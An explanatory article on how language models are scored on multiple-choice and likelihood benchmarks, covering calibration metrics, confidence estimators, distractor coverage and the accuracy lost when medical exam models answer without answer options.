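# Listing wrong answers in advance: what multiple-choice and likelihood tests show about a language model's confidence

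## How multiple-choice accuracy and confidence are computed

A large language model is a program that continues text. Researchers test these models on fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks. Many benchmarks use the multiple-choice format of school and licensing exams, in which each question has one correct answer and a few wrong ones, called distractors. A program can grade the test by comparing the model's choices with an answer key. Because a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, an evaluator can also measure how strongly it favours the correct answer over the distractors and report the result as the model's confidence.

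Medicine supplies some of the best-known sets. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, collected about 193,000 four-option questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and practice tests. The options are short, 2.7 tokens on average (a token is a word or a piece of one), and in the sample that they sorted by hand, 22% of the answers were names of drugs. A question in that style might run:

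> Which drug is the antidote of choice in paracetamol poisoning?
> A. Naloxone
> B. Acetylcysteine
> C. Flumazenil
> D. Atropine

Acetylcysteine is correct. The three distractors are real antidotes to other poisons: naloxone to opioids, flumazenil to benzodiazepines, atropine to organophosphates.

### Three ways to put the question

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next piece of text. The probability of a longer string follows by multiplication. Suppose a model splits "acetylcysteine" into "acetyl", "cyst" and "eine". After the question it gives "acetyl" a probability of 0.50; once "acetyl" stands there, it gives "cyst" 0.80; and then "eine" 0.90. The whole string has probability 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.36. Software adds logarithms instead of multiplying, and the sum, here −1.02, is the string's log-likelihood. In the notation of Qian,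 Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, an option a with tokens a₁, a₂, … after a context x has the log-likelihood

ℓ(a) = Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁).

In likelihood scoring, evaluators use these numbers without having the model generate any text. The method has two main forms.

In the cloze form, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator appends each option's text in turn and computes its log-likelihood. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options cannot matter, because the model never sees them together. If naloxone gets a probability of 0.05, flumazenil 0.03 and atropine 0.01, and the correct answer, acetylcysteine, scores higher than all three, the model earns a point. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model earns a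 point.

Raw log-likelihood tends to favour short options because each extra token adds a negative number to the sum. Evaluators therefore often divide the sum by the option's length in tokens, characters or bytes. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes this as length normalisation.

A phrase can also score well simply because it is common in print. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) lists this as a problem with cloze prompts, which mix up how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as ordinary language. One remedy is to subtract the option's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question.

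The lettered form avoids that problem. The prompt lists all four options with their letters and ends with "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) counts this among the most common methods but cites evidence that models are biased towards particular letters and positions in the list. In a hybrid form, the prompt lists the options without letters and the evaluator scores their full texts.

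Reading the answer from a single token position can fail in two ways. If a model would open with "I believe the answer is B", its first token is "I", and the letter probabilities describe something it was not about to write. If it would open with "A possible answer could be B", the article "A" can be mistaken for option A. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) calls the first failure misalignment and the second misinterpretation. Such failures are not rare. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the first-token choices of chat-tuned models with the answers they went on to write, and found mismatches even when the prompt forced the reply to start with an option letter. An evaluator can instead let the model write its reply and extract the letter from it. This may be the only method available for closed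 models, as it was in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which had no access to their token probabilities.

In free generation, the model receives the question without the answer options and writes an answer in its own words. The evaluator grades that answer against a reference, usually the text of the correct option. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes this conversion for MedQA, a set drawn from the United States medical licensing exam, and adds a check for questions that depend on their options or on a missing image. Many questions depend on one or the other. For example, "Which of the following is least likely" has no answer without the options, and *Med-R³* (2025) excludes such questions, along with any that lack a unique best answer. The paracetamol question can still be answered without its options.

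Free answers are harder to grade because a model might write "acetylcysteine", "N-acetylcysteine" or "NAC", which all name the same drug. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) grades free answers by exact match after lowercasing. If the reference answer is "acetylcysteine", this would accept only the first. A looser rule accepts an answer if it contains the reference or the reference contains it. That rule would accept "N-acetylcysteine" but still reject "NAC", and it would also accept "acetylcysteine or naloxone". *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) uses a separate model to judge the answers.

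The choice among these formats can change which model scores best. Qian and colleagues evaluated six small Norwegian models throughout training with two setups. One used cloze prompts and measured accuracy, while the other used lettered prompts and measured the probability of the correct answer. The setups also differed in normalisation and in how they averaged scores. By the end of training, the two setups ranked the models in largely opposite orders (a rank correlation of −0.6). Across their wider experiments, Qian and colleagues preferred cloze prompts for small models and found lettered prompts increasingly competitive for larger ones. This seems reasonable, since a model must be able to connect a letter with the text beside it before its letter probabilities are informative.

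### Calibration and how to measure it

Accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first. A model that gives acetylcysteine a probability of 0.36 and naloxone 0.35 gets the same point as one that gives them 0.36 and 0.05. Confidence is supposed to provide the missing information. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

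Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the mismatch. The evaluator sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all answers. Suppose a model answers twenty exam questions and its confidence takes just three values:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
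|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.17. The model is too confident in the first two rows and not confident enough in the third, and because ECE uses the size of each gap without its sign, these errors do not cancel. (Average confidence is 0.69 and overall accuracy 0.60, a difference of only 0.09.)

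The Brier score does not require grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer has a squared error of 0.01 and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.81. The Brier score for the twenty answers above is 0.26, and lower scores are better. Some work uses the same name for a slightly different sum. For example, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) adds up squared errors over all the listed options, including the distractors.

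AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The table has 12 × 8 = 96 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 41 pairs and ties in 34, so the AUROC is (41 + 34/2)/96 = 58/96, or about 0.60.

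Judging a model takes more than one of these measures. If the model above had attached 0.6 to all twenty answers, its ECE would drop to zero and its Brier score to 0.24, both improvements. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and its confidence would be useless to a doctor deciding which answers to double-check.

ECE also depends on accuracy. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work through the case where every answer has the same confidence q and a share a of the answers is right, so that ECE is |a − q|. If two models both have a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, the one that gets 80% right has an ECE of 0.1 and the one that gets 50% right has an ECE of 0.4. In 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, the larger one model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (a correlation of −0.67). Accuracy can also change ECE when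 one model is tested in two formats. If the model is already overconfident and the harder format lowers its accuracy but leaves its confidence unchanged, ECE rises by as much as accuracy falls.

### Four kinds of confidence

All of these measures require a confidence figure. Researchers get that figure in at least four ways, which can give very different results for the same answer.

**Token probability** is the figure from the cloze calculation, 0.36 for "acetylcysteine". To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. This mean is not the probability of any text the model might write, and it depends heavily on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it, for five open models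 on four question sets. The average score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Scores after the bare question were mostly too low for the models' accuracy, while scores after the original prompt were too high in all twenty combinations of model and question set. A claim that a model is over- or underconfident by this measure therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt.

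**Stated confidence** is the probability a model gives when a prompt asks for its best guess and how likely that guess is to be correct. The model might write "acetylcysteine, 0.95". This method works with any model that can write, including closed ones, but the stated probabilities tend to be too high. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites a growing body of work that finds current models systematically overconfident, and finds that reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good outputs, can make calibration worse. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

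**P(True)** is the probability a model gives to the token "True" when the prompt shows a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. It can be better calibrated than the likelihood of the answer itself. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a version of this method gave the small model Phi-2 an ECE of 0.06 on a set of school science questions, compared with 0.13 for both summed and length-averaged likelihood. For a second model, the method's ECE was 0.34, which was better than likelihood but still not well calibrated.

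P(True), like every method that reads probabilities at one position, can fail by reading the wrong token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) examined the default version in lm-polygraph, a software library of confidence estimators. Its prompt labels the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the three Qwen3 models tested were about to write a letter, but the library read the probability of the word "True". On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the words "True" and "False" together typically held less than a billionth of the probability, and the resulting confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. Scoring the letters after a short prefilled phrase raised the AUROC to 0.63 on MMLU and to 0.87 on trivia questions, so the models had at least some ability to judge their answers that the default version missed.

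**Agreement among samples**, or self-consistency, asks the question several times with some randomness and counts how often the same answer appears. Ten runs of the paracetamol question might produce "acetylcysteine" four times, "N-acetylcysteine" or "NAC" twice, methionine (an older antidote) three times and activated charcoal once. Grouping these by meaning gives acetylcysteine six of the ten, a confidence of 0.6. This is the only one of the four methods that directly estimates open probability, the chance that the model, answering freely, gives a particular answer in any wording. It also works without access to token probabilities. But a model can repeat the same mistake ten times, and the method takes a lot of computation with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

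Those models are hard for the other methods too. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, argue that token-level signals become hard to use over thousands of tokens, and that a long argument can leave a model overconfident in a flawed conclusion. They tested more than ten estimators on six reasoning models, using questions that included medical, legal and financial ones. No single method achieved both the best average AUROC (0.67) and the best average ECE (0.15).

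Multiple-choice evaluations often use another figure, derived from token probability. In the paracetamol question, the four listed options hold 0.36 + 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.45 of the probability. Dividing 0.36 by 0.45 gives 0.80, the model's closed-list confidence in acetylcysteine. This figure compares acetylcysteine only with the other listed options. The calculation excludes methionine, which appeared in three of the ten free answers, while none of the listed wrong options appeared in any. A model can also rank an option first while endorsing it only weakly. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) found that models that reliably picked the right option could still rate others as correct to some extent.

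## What happens to a probability when only the listed answers count

The four options in the paracetamol question held only 0.45 of the model's probability. A short calculation shows how much leaving out the other 0.55 can change closed-list confidence.

Let p be the probability of the correct answer, D the combined probability of the distractors, and U the probability of everything unlisted. Assume for now that every answer has only one wording, so that p is also its open probability. Since p, D and U add up to 1,

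closed-list confidence = p / (p + D) = p / (1 − U),

and therefore

p = closed-list confidence × (1 − U).

For paracetamol, multiplying 0.80 by 0.45 recovers the original probability p, 0.36. An evaluator who scores option texts knows p before dividing, but a reader who sees only the published confidence needs U to calculate it.

### Two capitals

An evaluator might ask a small model with unreliable knowledge of geography for the capitals of Australia and Turkey, then score the text of four options for each.

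| Question | Correct answer (p) | Distractors (D) | Unlisted (U) | Closed-list confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra: 0.12 | Perth, Darwin, Hobart: 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Capital of Turkey | Ankara: 0.60 | Istanbul, Izmir, Bursa: 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The model is five times as likely to answer "Ankara" as "Canberra", yet its closed-list confidence is higher for Canberra. This is because the Australian list omits Sydney, while the Turkish list includes the tempting wrong answer, Istanbul. If Sydney has a probability of 0.80, out of the 0.85 on unlisted answers, the model will answer "Sydney" four times in five when asked without a list, but its confidence in Canberra on the multiple-choice test will still be 0.80.

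A large U does not prove that a wrong answer is more probable than the correct one. The model could spread the 0.85 over many replies, but it would need at least eight to keep each one below Canberra's 0.12. For Turkey, no unlisted answer can be more probable than Ankara, because all the unlisted answers together have a probability of only 0.10.

Removing wrong answers cannot lower the correct answer's rank. A model that always picks its most probable answer will therefore also be at least as accurate with the list as without it, provided the list doesn't change the model's underlying probabilities. Measuring how much worse real models do without options requires experiments.

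### Distractor coverage

U mixes two things: how often the model is wrong, and how many of its wrong answers the test's author thought to list. Distractor coverage, C, isolates the second. It is the share of the model's wrong-answer probability that falls on the listed distractors. If all the wordings of an answer count together, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer, the wrong answers hold 1 − p in total. Then C = D / (1 − p), and

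closed-list confidence = p / (p + C(1 − p)).

With full coverage the result is simply p. It rises as coverage falls:

| Open probability p | C = 1 | C = 0.5 | C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

A model that gives the right answer half the time can thus show a confidence of 0.91 if the distractors include only a tenth of its mistakes. The formula is simpler in odds, where the closed-list odds equal the open odds divided by the coverage, C. At p = 0.5 the open odds are 1 to 1, and a coverage of 0.1 turns them into 10 to 1. A published confidence of 0.90 means closed-list odds of 9 to 1, so the open probability is 0.82 if coverage is 0.5 and 0.47 if it is 0.1.

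Coverage is about 0.03 for the Australian list (0.03/0.88) and 0.75 for the Turkish one (0.30/0.40), and this difference reverses the ranking. If coverage were the same for every question, closed-list confidence would still overstate p, but it would rank the questions correctly, and a single correction would fix the overstatement.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes a simplification of this kind, for convenience, in a model of majority votes over repeated answers. It assumes that each wrong answer receives a fixed share of the probability not given to the correct answer, which would make the coverage of a given set of distractors constant. The paper also tentatively suggests that larger models may have stronger preferences among wrong answers. A stronger preference raises coverage if the preferred wrong answer is on the list and lowers it if not, so coverage probably varies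 between models as well as between questions.

### When the unlisted answers are correct

Most answers have more than one wording. In the paracetamol question, "N-acetylcysteine" and "NAC" are part of the unlisted 0.55, although both are right. Scoring only the listed text leaves out their probability, which can make closed-list confidence too low.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different strings for the same idea compete for a fixed total of probability. One example asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and offers "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but a language model is much more likely to write "bathtub". Suppose it gives "bathtub" 0.80, "whirlpool bath" 0.02, "puddle" 0.03 and the two cups 0.01 between them. Closed-list confidence in the correct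 option is then 0.02/0.06, or 0.33. "Puddle" ranks first and the model is marked wrong, even though at least 0.82 of its probability is on the right idea. Multiplying the closed-list confidence by the total probability of the listed answers (0.33 × 0.06) still gives 0.02, but this is only the probability of the exact phrase "whirlpool bath".

A rare wording of an answer can reverse a model's choice. Holtzman and colleagues report that when OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked for the most populous nation in North America, it ranked "USA" above "Canada", but ranked "Canada" first when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA".

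Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions to show that wording was responsible. They used COPA, a set of cause-and-effect items such as "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the usual direction, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and an equally good answer, "it was 3:30AM", about −20. They then put each option first and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after it, so that the model scored the same string every time. The log-probability was now about −12 after either version of the time.

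Most questions cannot be reversed this way. The paper's general remedy is to divide an option's probability with the question by its probability without it, which is the correction for common phrases mentioned earlier, expressed as a ratio. For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%. Even where the ratio improves the ranking, it cannot replace p, because it is not a probability and can exceed 1.

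Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer would solve the problem in principle. If the other names for acetylcysteine hold 0.20 of the unlisted 0.55, and the three distractors have no other names that matter, then p is 0.56, closed-list confidence is 0.56/0.65 or 0.86, and coverage is 0.09/0.44 or about 0.20. The original figure of 0.80 was too low for a comparison among the four drugs because it missed some correct wordings. It still greatly overestimated how often the model would give the right answer when answering freely, which is 0.56.

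Evaluators cannot list every wording of an answer, but they can sometimes show that the missing wordings would not change which option wins. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured the total probability of the listed strings, which is 1 − U, where U is the unlisted probability. If U is smaller than the gap between the top two options, the top option wins however U is divided among synonyms. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains, and giving all of it to synonyms of "puddle" would raise that option to only 0.45.

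They applied this check to six models. The largest GPT-3 base model passed it on 0.5% of their questions from MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, when the prompt held only the question, and on 4.6% after eight solved examples. The listed strings hold very little of the probability in this format. A failed check means only that the evaluator cannot rule out a different winner. At the level of strings, U includes correct paraphrases and continuations that don't answer the question as well as wrong answers, so a large U does not mean that the model is mostly wrong. Holtzman and colleagues mention that replies such as "I don't know" often receive high probability. To learn how much of U consists of wrong answers, an evaluator has to sample replies and sort them by meaning.

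### Why letters do not give the open probability

The identity relates probabilities within a single distribution, the one that follows the bare question. Adding the options to the prompt changes that distribution. With a lettered list of options and eight examples in the prompt, the same GPT-3 model passed the check on 98.4% of the MMLU questions, but this result does not show that the problem is solved for the bare question.

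Wiegreffe and colleagues gave models the MMLU answer options without the questions, to separate the effect of the list from that of the question. On average, the listed answers received 67% of the probability, compared with roughly 0% when the prompt contained neither question nor options. Adding the question raised the listed answers' share by only about 3 points but raised accuracy by about 12. The share is therefore high mostly because the prompt shows which answers are allowed, and it is weak evidence that the model can answer the question.

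In a lettered version of the Australian question, the letters A to D might hold nearly all the probability, with 0.80 or 0.95 on the letter for Canberra. U would then be close to zero, and multiplying by 1 − U would change almost nothing. The evaluator could not recover Canberra's open probability of 0.12 from these numbers, because the prompt has already excluded Sydney.

Scoring option texts after the bare question avoids this difficulty, but the arithmetic has two further conditions. The scores must be raw probabilities, because length-normalised scores, such as the 0.71 for "acetylcysteine", do not add up to a meaningful total and so give no equivalent of U. Also, no option can be the beginning of another. If one option is "2" and another is "200", the probability that a reply begins with "2" may already include the probability of "200". At most 24 of the 1,140 MMLU questions that Wiegreffe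 and colleagues used had options that overlapped in this way.

### Distractors and the forecasting of accuracy

Since 1 − U differs between models, dividing by it can also obscure how models improve. Developers want to predict a large model's abilities from smaller models before paying to train it. Loss, the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to text, falls smoothly as training compute grows, but benchmark accuracy changes much less regularly.

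Schaeffer and colleagues located much of the trouble in the step from the whole vocabulary to the listed options. They tested five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), including partly trained versions, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question they measured how closely a score tracked training compute within a family, and they repeated this for each stage of the calculation:

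log-likelihood of the correct option → its probability → closed-list confidence → accuracy or Brier score.

On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-likelihood of the correct option was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Turning log-likelihood into probability doesn't change the order of the models, so rank correlations stayed the same. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score changed the correlations little, while switching to accuracy lowered them again. This ordering of the measures held in at least 82% of comparisons across benchmarks, model families and summary statistics, for every type of correlation used.

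Schaeffer and colleagues explain that a forecast of p alone does not determine the result. Suppose the correct option on a four-option question has a probability of 0.4. If the model divides the other 0.6 evenly among the distractors, each gets 0.2 and the model is marked correct. If one distractor gets all 0.6, the model is marked wrong. The coverage formula also applies to a case they did not discuss, in which all 0.6 goes to answers that are not on the list. Closed-list confidence is then 1.0, and the model is marked correct even if it usually gives the same unlisted wrong answer when it can answer freely.

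Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because accuracy depends on whether any distractor is more probable than the correct option on each question. Distractor probabilities tended to rise with the correct option's as compute grew, perhaps because better-trained models put less probability on text that is not an answer. But for any given probability of the correct option, they varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested forecasting each distractor's probability separately, but left open whether this can be done. The arithmetic also applies to today's largest models, but the effects may differ in size there, because none of the models studied had more than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

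More recent work separates the two kinds of measure. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) defines loss and the probability of the correct choice using that choice alone, and uses the other options only for accuracy. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) measured how much models gain when the prompt includes passages looked up for the question. The likelihood of the correct answer improved most for smaller, less-trained models, but its likelihood relative to the other options improved most for larger, more heavily trained ones. This reversal appeared on five of six benchmarks, and it occurred once the score included the competing options, even when the model didn't have to pick one.

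*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes benchmark accuracy as harder to predict than loss. It uses hints to give models varying amounts of help with each question, then fits accuracy to both the amount of help and model size. The median error in forecasting the largest model's accuracy was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a fit without hints. Some of the smaller models scored close to zero, which suggests that some of the tests were not multiple-choice, since guessing on a four-option test earns 25%. Distractors are therefore probably not the only reason accuracy is hard to forecast.

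### What happens when an option is removed

Dividing by the listed total removes the unlisted answers and keeps the relative odds of the rest. Canberra is four times as probable as its three distractors combined when Sydney is available, and the calculation keeps that ratio when Sydney is removed. Whether a model that sees the options also keeps it would need to be tested.

Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested it on decision models, which read a text and a set of options and return a probability for each option without writing anything. The study used three models, Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. The models chose software tools for a request (MetaTool), passages that support an answer (HotpotQA) and the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights violated in a court case (ECtHR). Each list in this test had at least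 two correct options. Munot deleted the correct option with the highest probability and gave the model the remaining options.

The probability of the next correct option rose sharply. For Jev on MetaTool, the average went from 0.11 to 0.71, although neither the request nor the tool had changed. Renormalisation accounts for most of that rise. If the deleted option had probability r and the others keep their ratios, each should rise to its old probability divided by 1 − r. For Jev on HotpotQA, the average predicted probability was 0.80 and the model returned 0.67, which is 0.13 lower. The table gives the returned probability minus the predicted one for every model and task, using only lists where the remaining options held at least 0.1 of the probability before the deletion.

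| Model | MetaTool | HotpotQA | ECtHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Liquid d1 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.09 |

The averages differ by 0.01 to 0.13, so renormalisation is a fair approximation for these models. Errors on individual questions could be larger, since they can cancel out in the average. The test also removed the correct option, so it does not show directly what happens when a tempting wrong answer is removed.

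Another of Munot's experiments gives a reason for caution about relative odds in general, because it shows that they can depend heavily on an option's position in the list. Each list contained five identical copies of one correct option, so each copy should have received a probability of 0.20. The average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of cases.

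*JevCascade* (Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether a model's ranking of a full list of options predicts its choice from a shorter one. Li and Chen ran six families of decision models on the full list, kept only the probabilities of the options on a shorter list, and predicted that the model would choose the highest-ranked of these. They then ran the models on the shorter lists. Predicted and actual accuracy differed by at most 4.2 percentage points in all but one of the main comparisons, where they differed by 5.2. For one family, Open-Jev, the predictions were exact when only the list changed.

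Predicting accuracy from the average probability of the correct option missed by 21.0 points, compared with 1.33 for the ranking method. This is weaker evidence against stable odds than it looks, because an overconfident model would fail the test even if the ratios between the options' probabilities stayed the same. The experiment does establish that the top-ranked option usually stays on top when the list changes.

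The score still depends heavily on which answers are listed. On CLINC150, where a model sorts requests into 150 categories, Li and Chen kept the model and the 500 test requests fixed. Accuracy was 69.0% with all 150 categories listed and 95.4% with a selected five. It was 86.2% with fifteen random categories, but 62.2% with fifteen that the model had ranked as likely.

Generative models, whose prompts include the list, were less stable. Li and Chen gave two Qwen3 models one list of fifteen options and used the results to predict their accuracy on another list. The predictions were off by 1.6 to 15.8 points, compared with about 0.5 for decision models, and the larger Qwen3 model had the larger errors. A decision model processes the text once and uses the result to score each option. In a generative model, changing one option changes the prompt from which the model computes the probabilities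 of all the others. So an evaluator who deletes one letter's probability and renormalises the rest may not get the probabilities the model would give if that option were removed from the prompt.

### When the closed figure is the right one

Closed-list confidence is the conditional probability that the model gives the correct answer, given that it gives one of the listed answers. It is the figure to use when the real decision is limited to the same list. The probability of unlisted answers is irrelevant to a program that must send each customer request to one of 150 departments, or to an exam candidate who knows that one of the four options is correct. A doctor who types the paracetamol question into a chat window has no list, so the open probability matters instead.

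When the options cover every possibility by definition, U is zero, and an option's share of the list should equal its probability when someone asks about it alone. Li, He and Li (2026) checked this for Jev in *Beyond Calibration*, using 160 items with three mutually exclusive labels, such as whether a medical abstract supports a yes, a no or neither. They asked the model which label applied and, separately, whether each label was true. The two probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average, and the three from the separate questions added up to 1.14 instead of 1. Unlisted probability cannot explain the gap because no answers were missing, so the model's answers depended on the form of the question.

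Some decisions are limited to a list that may not contain a right answer. A clinic that stocks three antidotes can give only one of them, and the right one may not be in stock. Closed-list confidence still shows which of the three the model favours, but a high value does not mean that any of them would work. When Munot removed every correct option from the lists and offered no way to decline, the average confidence in the chosen option was still between 0.49 and 0.87.

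## How far accuracy falls when the answer options are withheld

Researchers measure how much accuracy a model loses without answer options by asking it the same questions with and without them. The loss for a real model cannot be calculated by arithmetic alone.

### Two tests on medical questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on 2,576 questions: 1,273 from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 303 from MedBullets, a bank of clinical cases for people preparing for the US licensing exam. Each model chose from four options in one run and wrote its own answer in another. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the written answer meant the same as the correct option. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them.

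All twelve models were less accurate without the answer options. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell the least, from 89.8% to 65.9%. The accuracy of MedGemma 4B, a small model that Google trained for medicine, fell the most, from 78.8% to 38.8%. The larger MedGemma 27B ranked fifth with the options and eighth without them.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, found a smaller fall, from 76.9% to 57.0%, with seven models and 1,035 diagnostic cases. They split each case into pieces, sent the model one piece per message, and asked for a diagnosis in the last message, either with options or without. A text-matching program first checked the diagnoses given without options. If it found no match, GPT-5-mini matched the diagnosis to one of the withheld options or to none, and an unmatched diagnosis counted as wrong.

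| Study | Question set | With options (%) | Without (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | MedQA | 88.0 | 59.3 | 28.7 |
| | MedMCQA | 76.3 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| | MedBullets | 78.0 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| Fang and colleagues | MedQA | 73.7 | 55.8 | 17.9 |
| | MedMCQA | 85.7 | 71.6 | 14.1 |
| | MedBullets | 63.1 | 39.3 | 23.8 |
| | Dermatology, public | 79.7 | 44.3 | 35.4 |
| | Dermatology, private | 86.9 | 62.2 | 24.7 |

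Without answer options, the models lost twice as many points on the 100 public dermatology cases, which come from educational materials, as they did on MedQA. The small model Qwen3-4B fell from 79% to 25% on these cases. On the 99 private cases, written by dermatologists, GPT-5-mini scored 100% with options and 84.8% without. Fang and colleagues do not test why the drop is larger in dermatology. One plausible reason is that many skin conditions sound alike in a written description, so a case without a photograph can leave a dozen diagnoses open, and the answer options cut these to a handful. The alternatives can be so close that the study's grading instructions specify that tinea nigra and tinea manuum, two fungal infections that can affect the hands, count as different diagnoses.

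MedMCQA had the largest fall in the first study and the smallest in the second. Different models cannot fully explain this, because MedGemma 27B was tested in both, and its accuracy on MedMCQA fell by 41.4 points in one and 13.8 in the other. The choice of questions probably matters a great deal. Fang and colleagues used 174 MedMCQA questions that ask for a diagnosis, which a model can name without seeing a list. Nananukul and Kejriwal sampled the whole set and do not report filtering out questions that need their options. One of their questions begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and a model could correctly complete that sentence in many ways that do not match the answer key.

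The two studies also differed in how much the models could write. Fang and colleagues allowed a short explanation with the free diagnoses but none with the multiple-choice answers. This may partly explain why MedGemma 27B scored 75.3% on MedQA with options in their test, compared with 92.0% in the other study.

In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, by contrast, models generally wrote less when the options were withheld. Counting prompt and reply together, MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and about 180 without, though the first figure includes a further 500 questions about research abstracts, which have longer prompts. The three models with the largest falls in accuracy also had the largest drops in token use, by a factor of about nine to eleven, compared with less than five for the other nine models. Two of the three are the MedGemma models, and Nananukul and Kejriwal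 suggest that medical training makes models more dependent on options. But the third, Qwen 3.5 9B, is a general-purpose model, so the three may also have lost accuracy because they reasoned less before answering. Shorter reasoning cannot explain every gap, though, since accuracy also fell when the free format allowed more explanation.

### How much guessing can explain

A model that knows nothing will still get a quarter of four-option questions right. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, its multiple-choice accuracy m is

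m = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (m − 0.25)/0.75.

An accuracy of 82.3% then corresponds to answering 76.4% of the questions correctly without guessing, which is 25.5 points above the 50.9% that the models got right without options. If the models had answered only 50.9% correctly without guessing and chosen randomly among the four options on the rest, they would have scored 50.9 + 49.1/4 = 63.2%. Random guessing therefore accounts for about 12 of the 31 points that the options added, leaving 19 that it does not explain.

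The same calculation raises Fang and colleagues' 57.0% to 67.8%, about 9 points below the observed 76.9%. Guessing would add slightly less because some of their questions had five options. Guessing explains a larger part of this gap, but not all of it.

The remaining points show how well the models chose when they could not produce the answer. Suppose seeing the options never made a model miss a question it had answered correctly without them. To go from 50.9% to 82.3%, the models would then have to choose correctly on 64% of the questions they had missed. If seeing the options did cause some misses, that rate must have been higher than 64%. A model that always ruled out two of the three distractors and guessed between the other two options would get only 50%.

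This rate ranks the models differently from the fall in points. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest fall, but when given the options it recovered 70% of the questions it had missed without them. Llama 3.1 8B fell by 33 points and recovered only 47%. The strong models fell less partly because they had missed fewer questions without the options, which left them fewer to gain.

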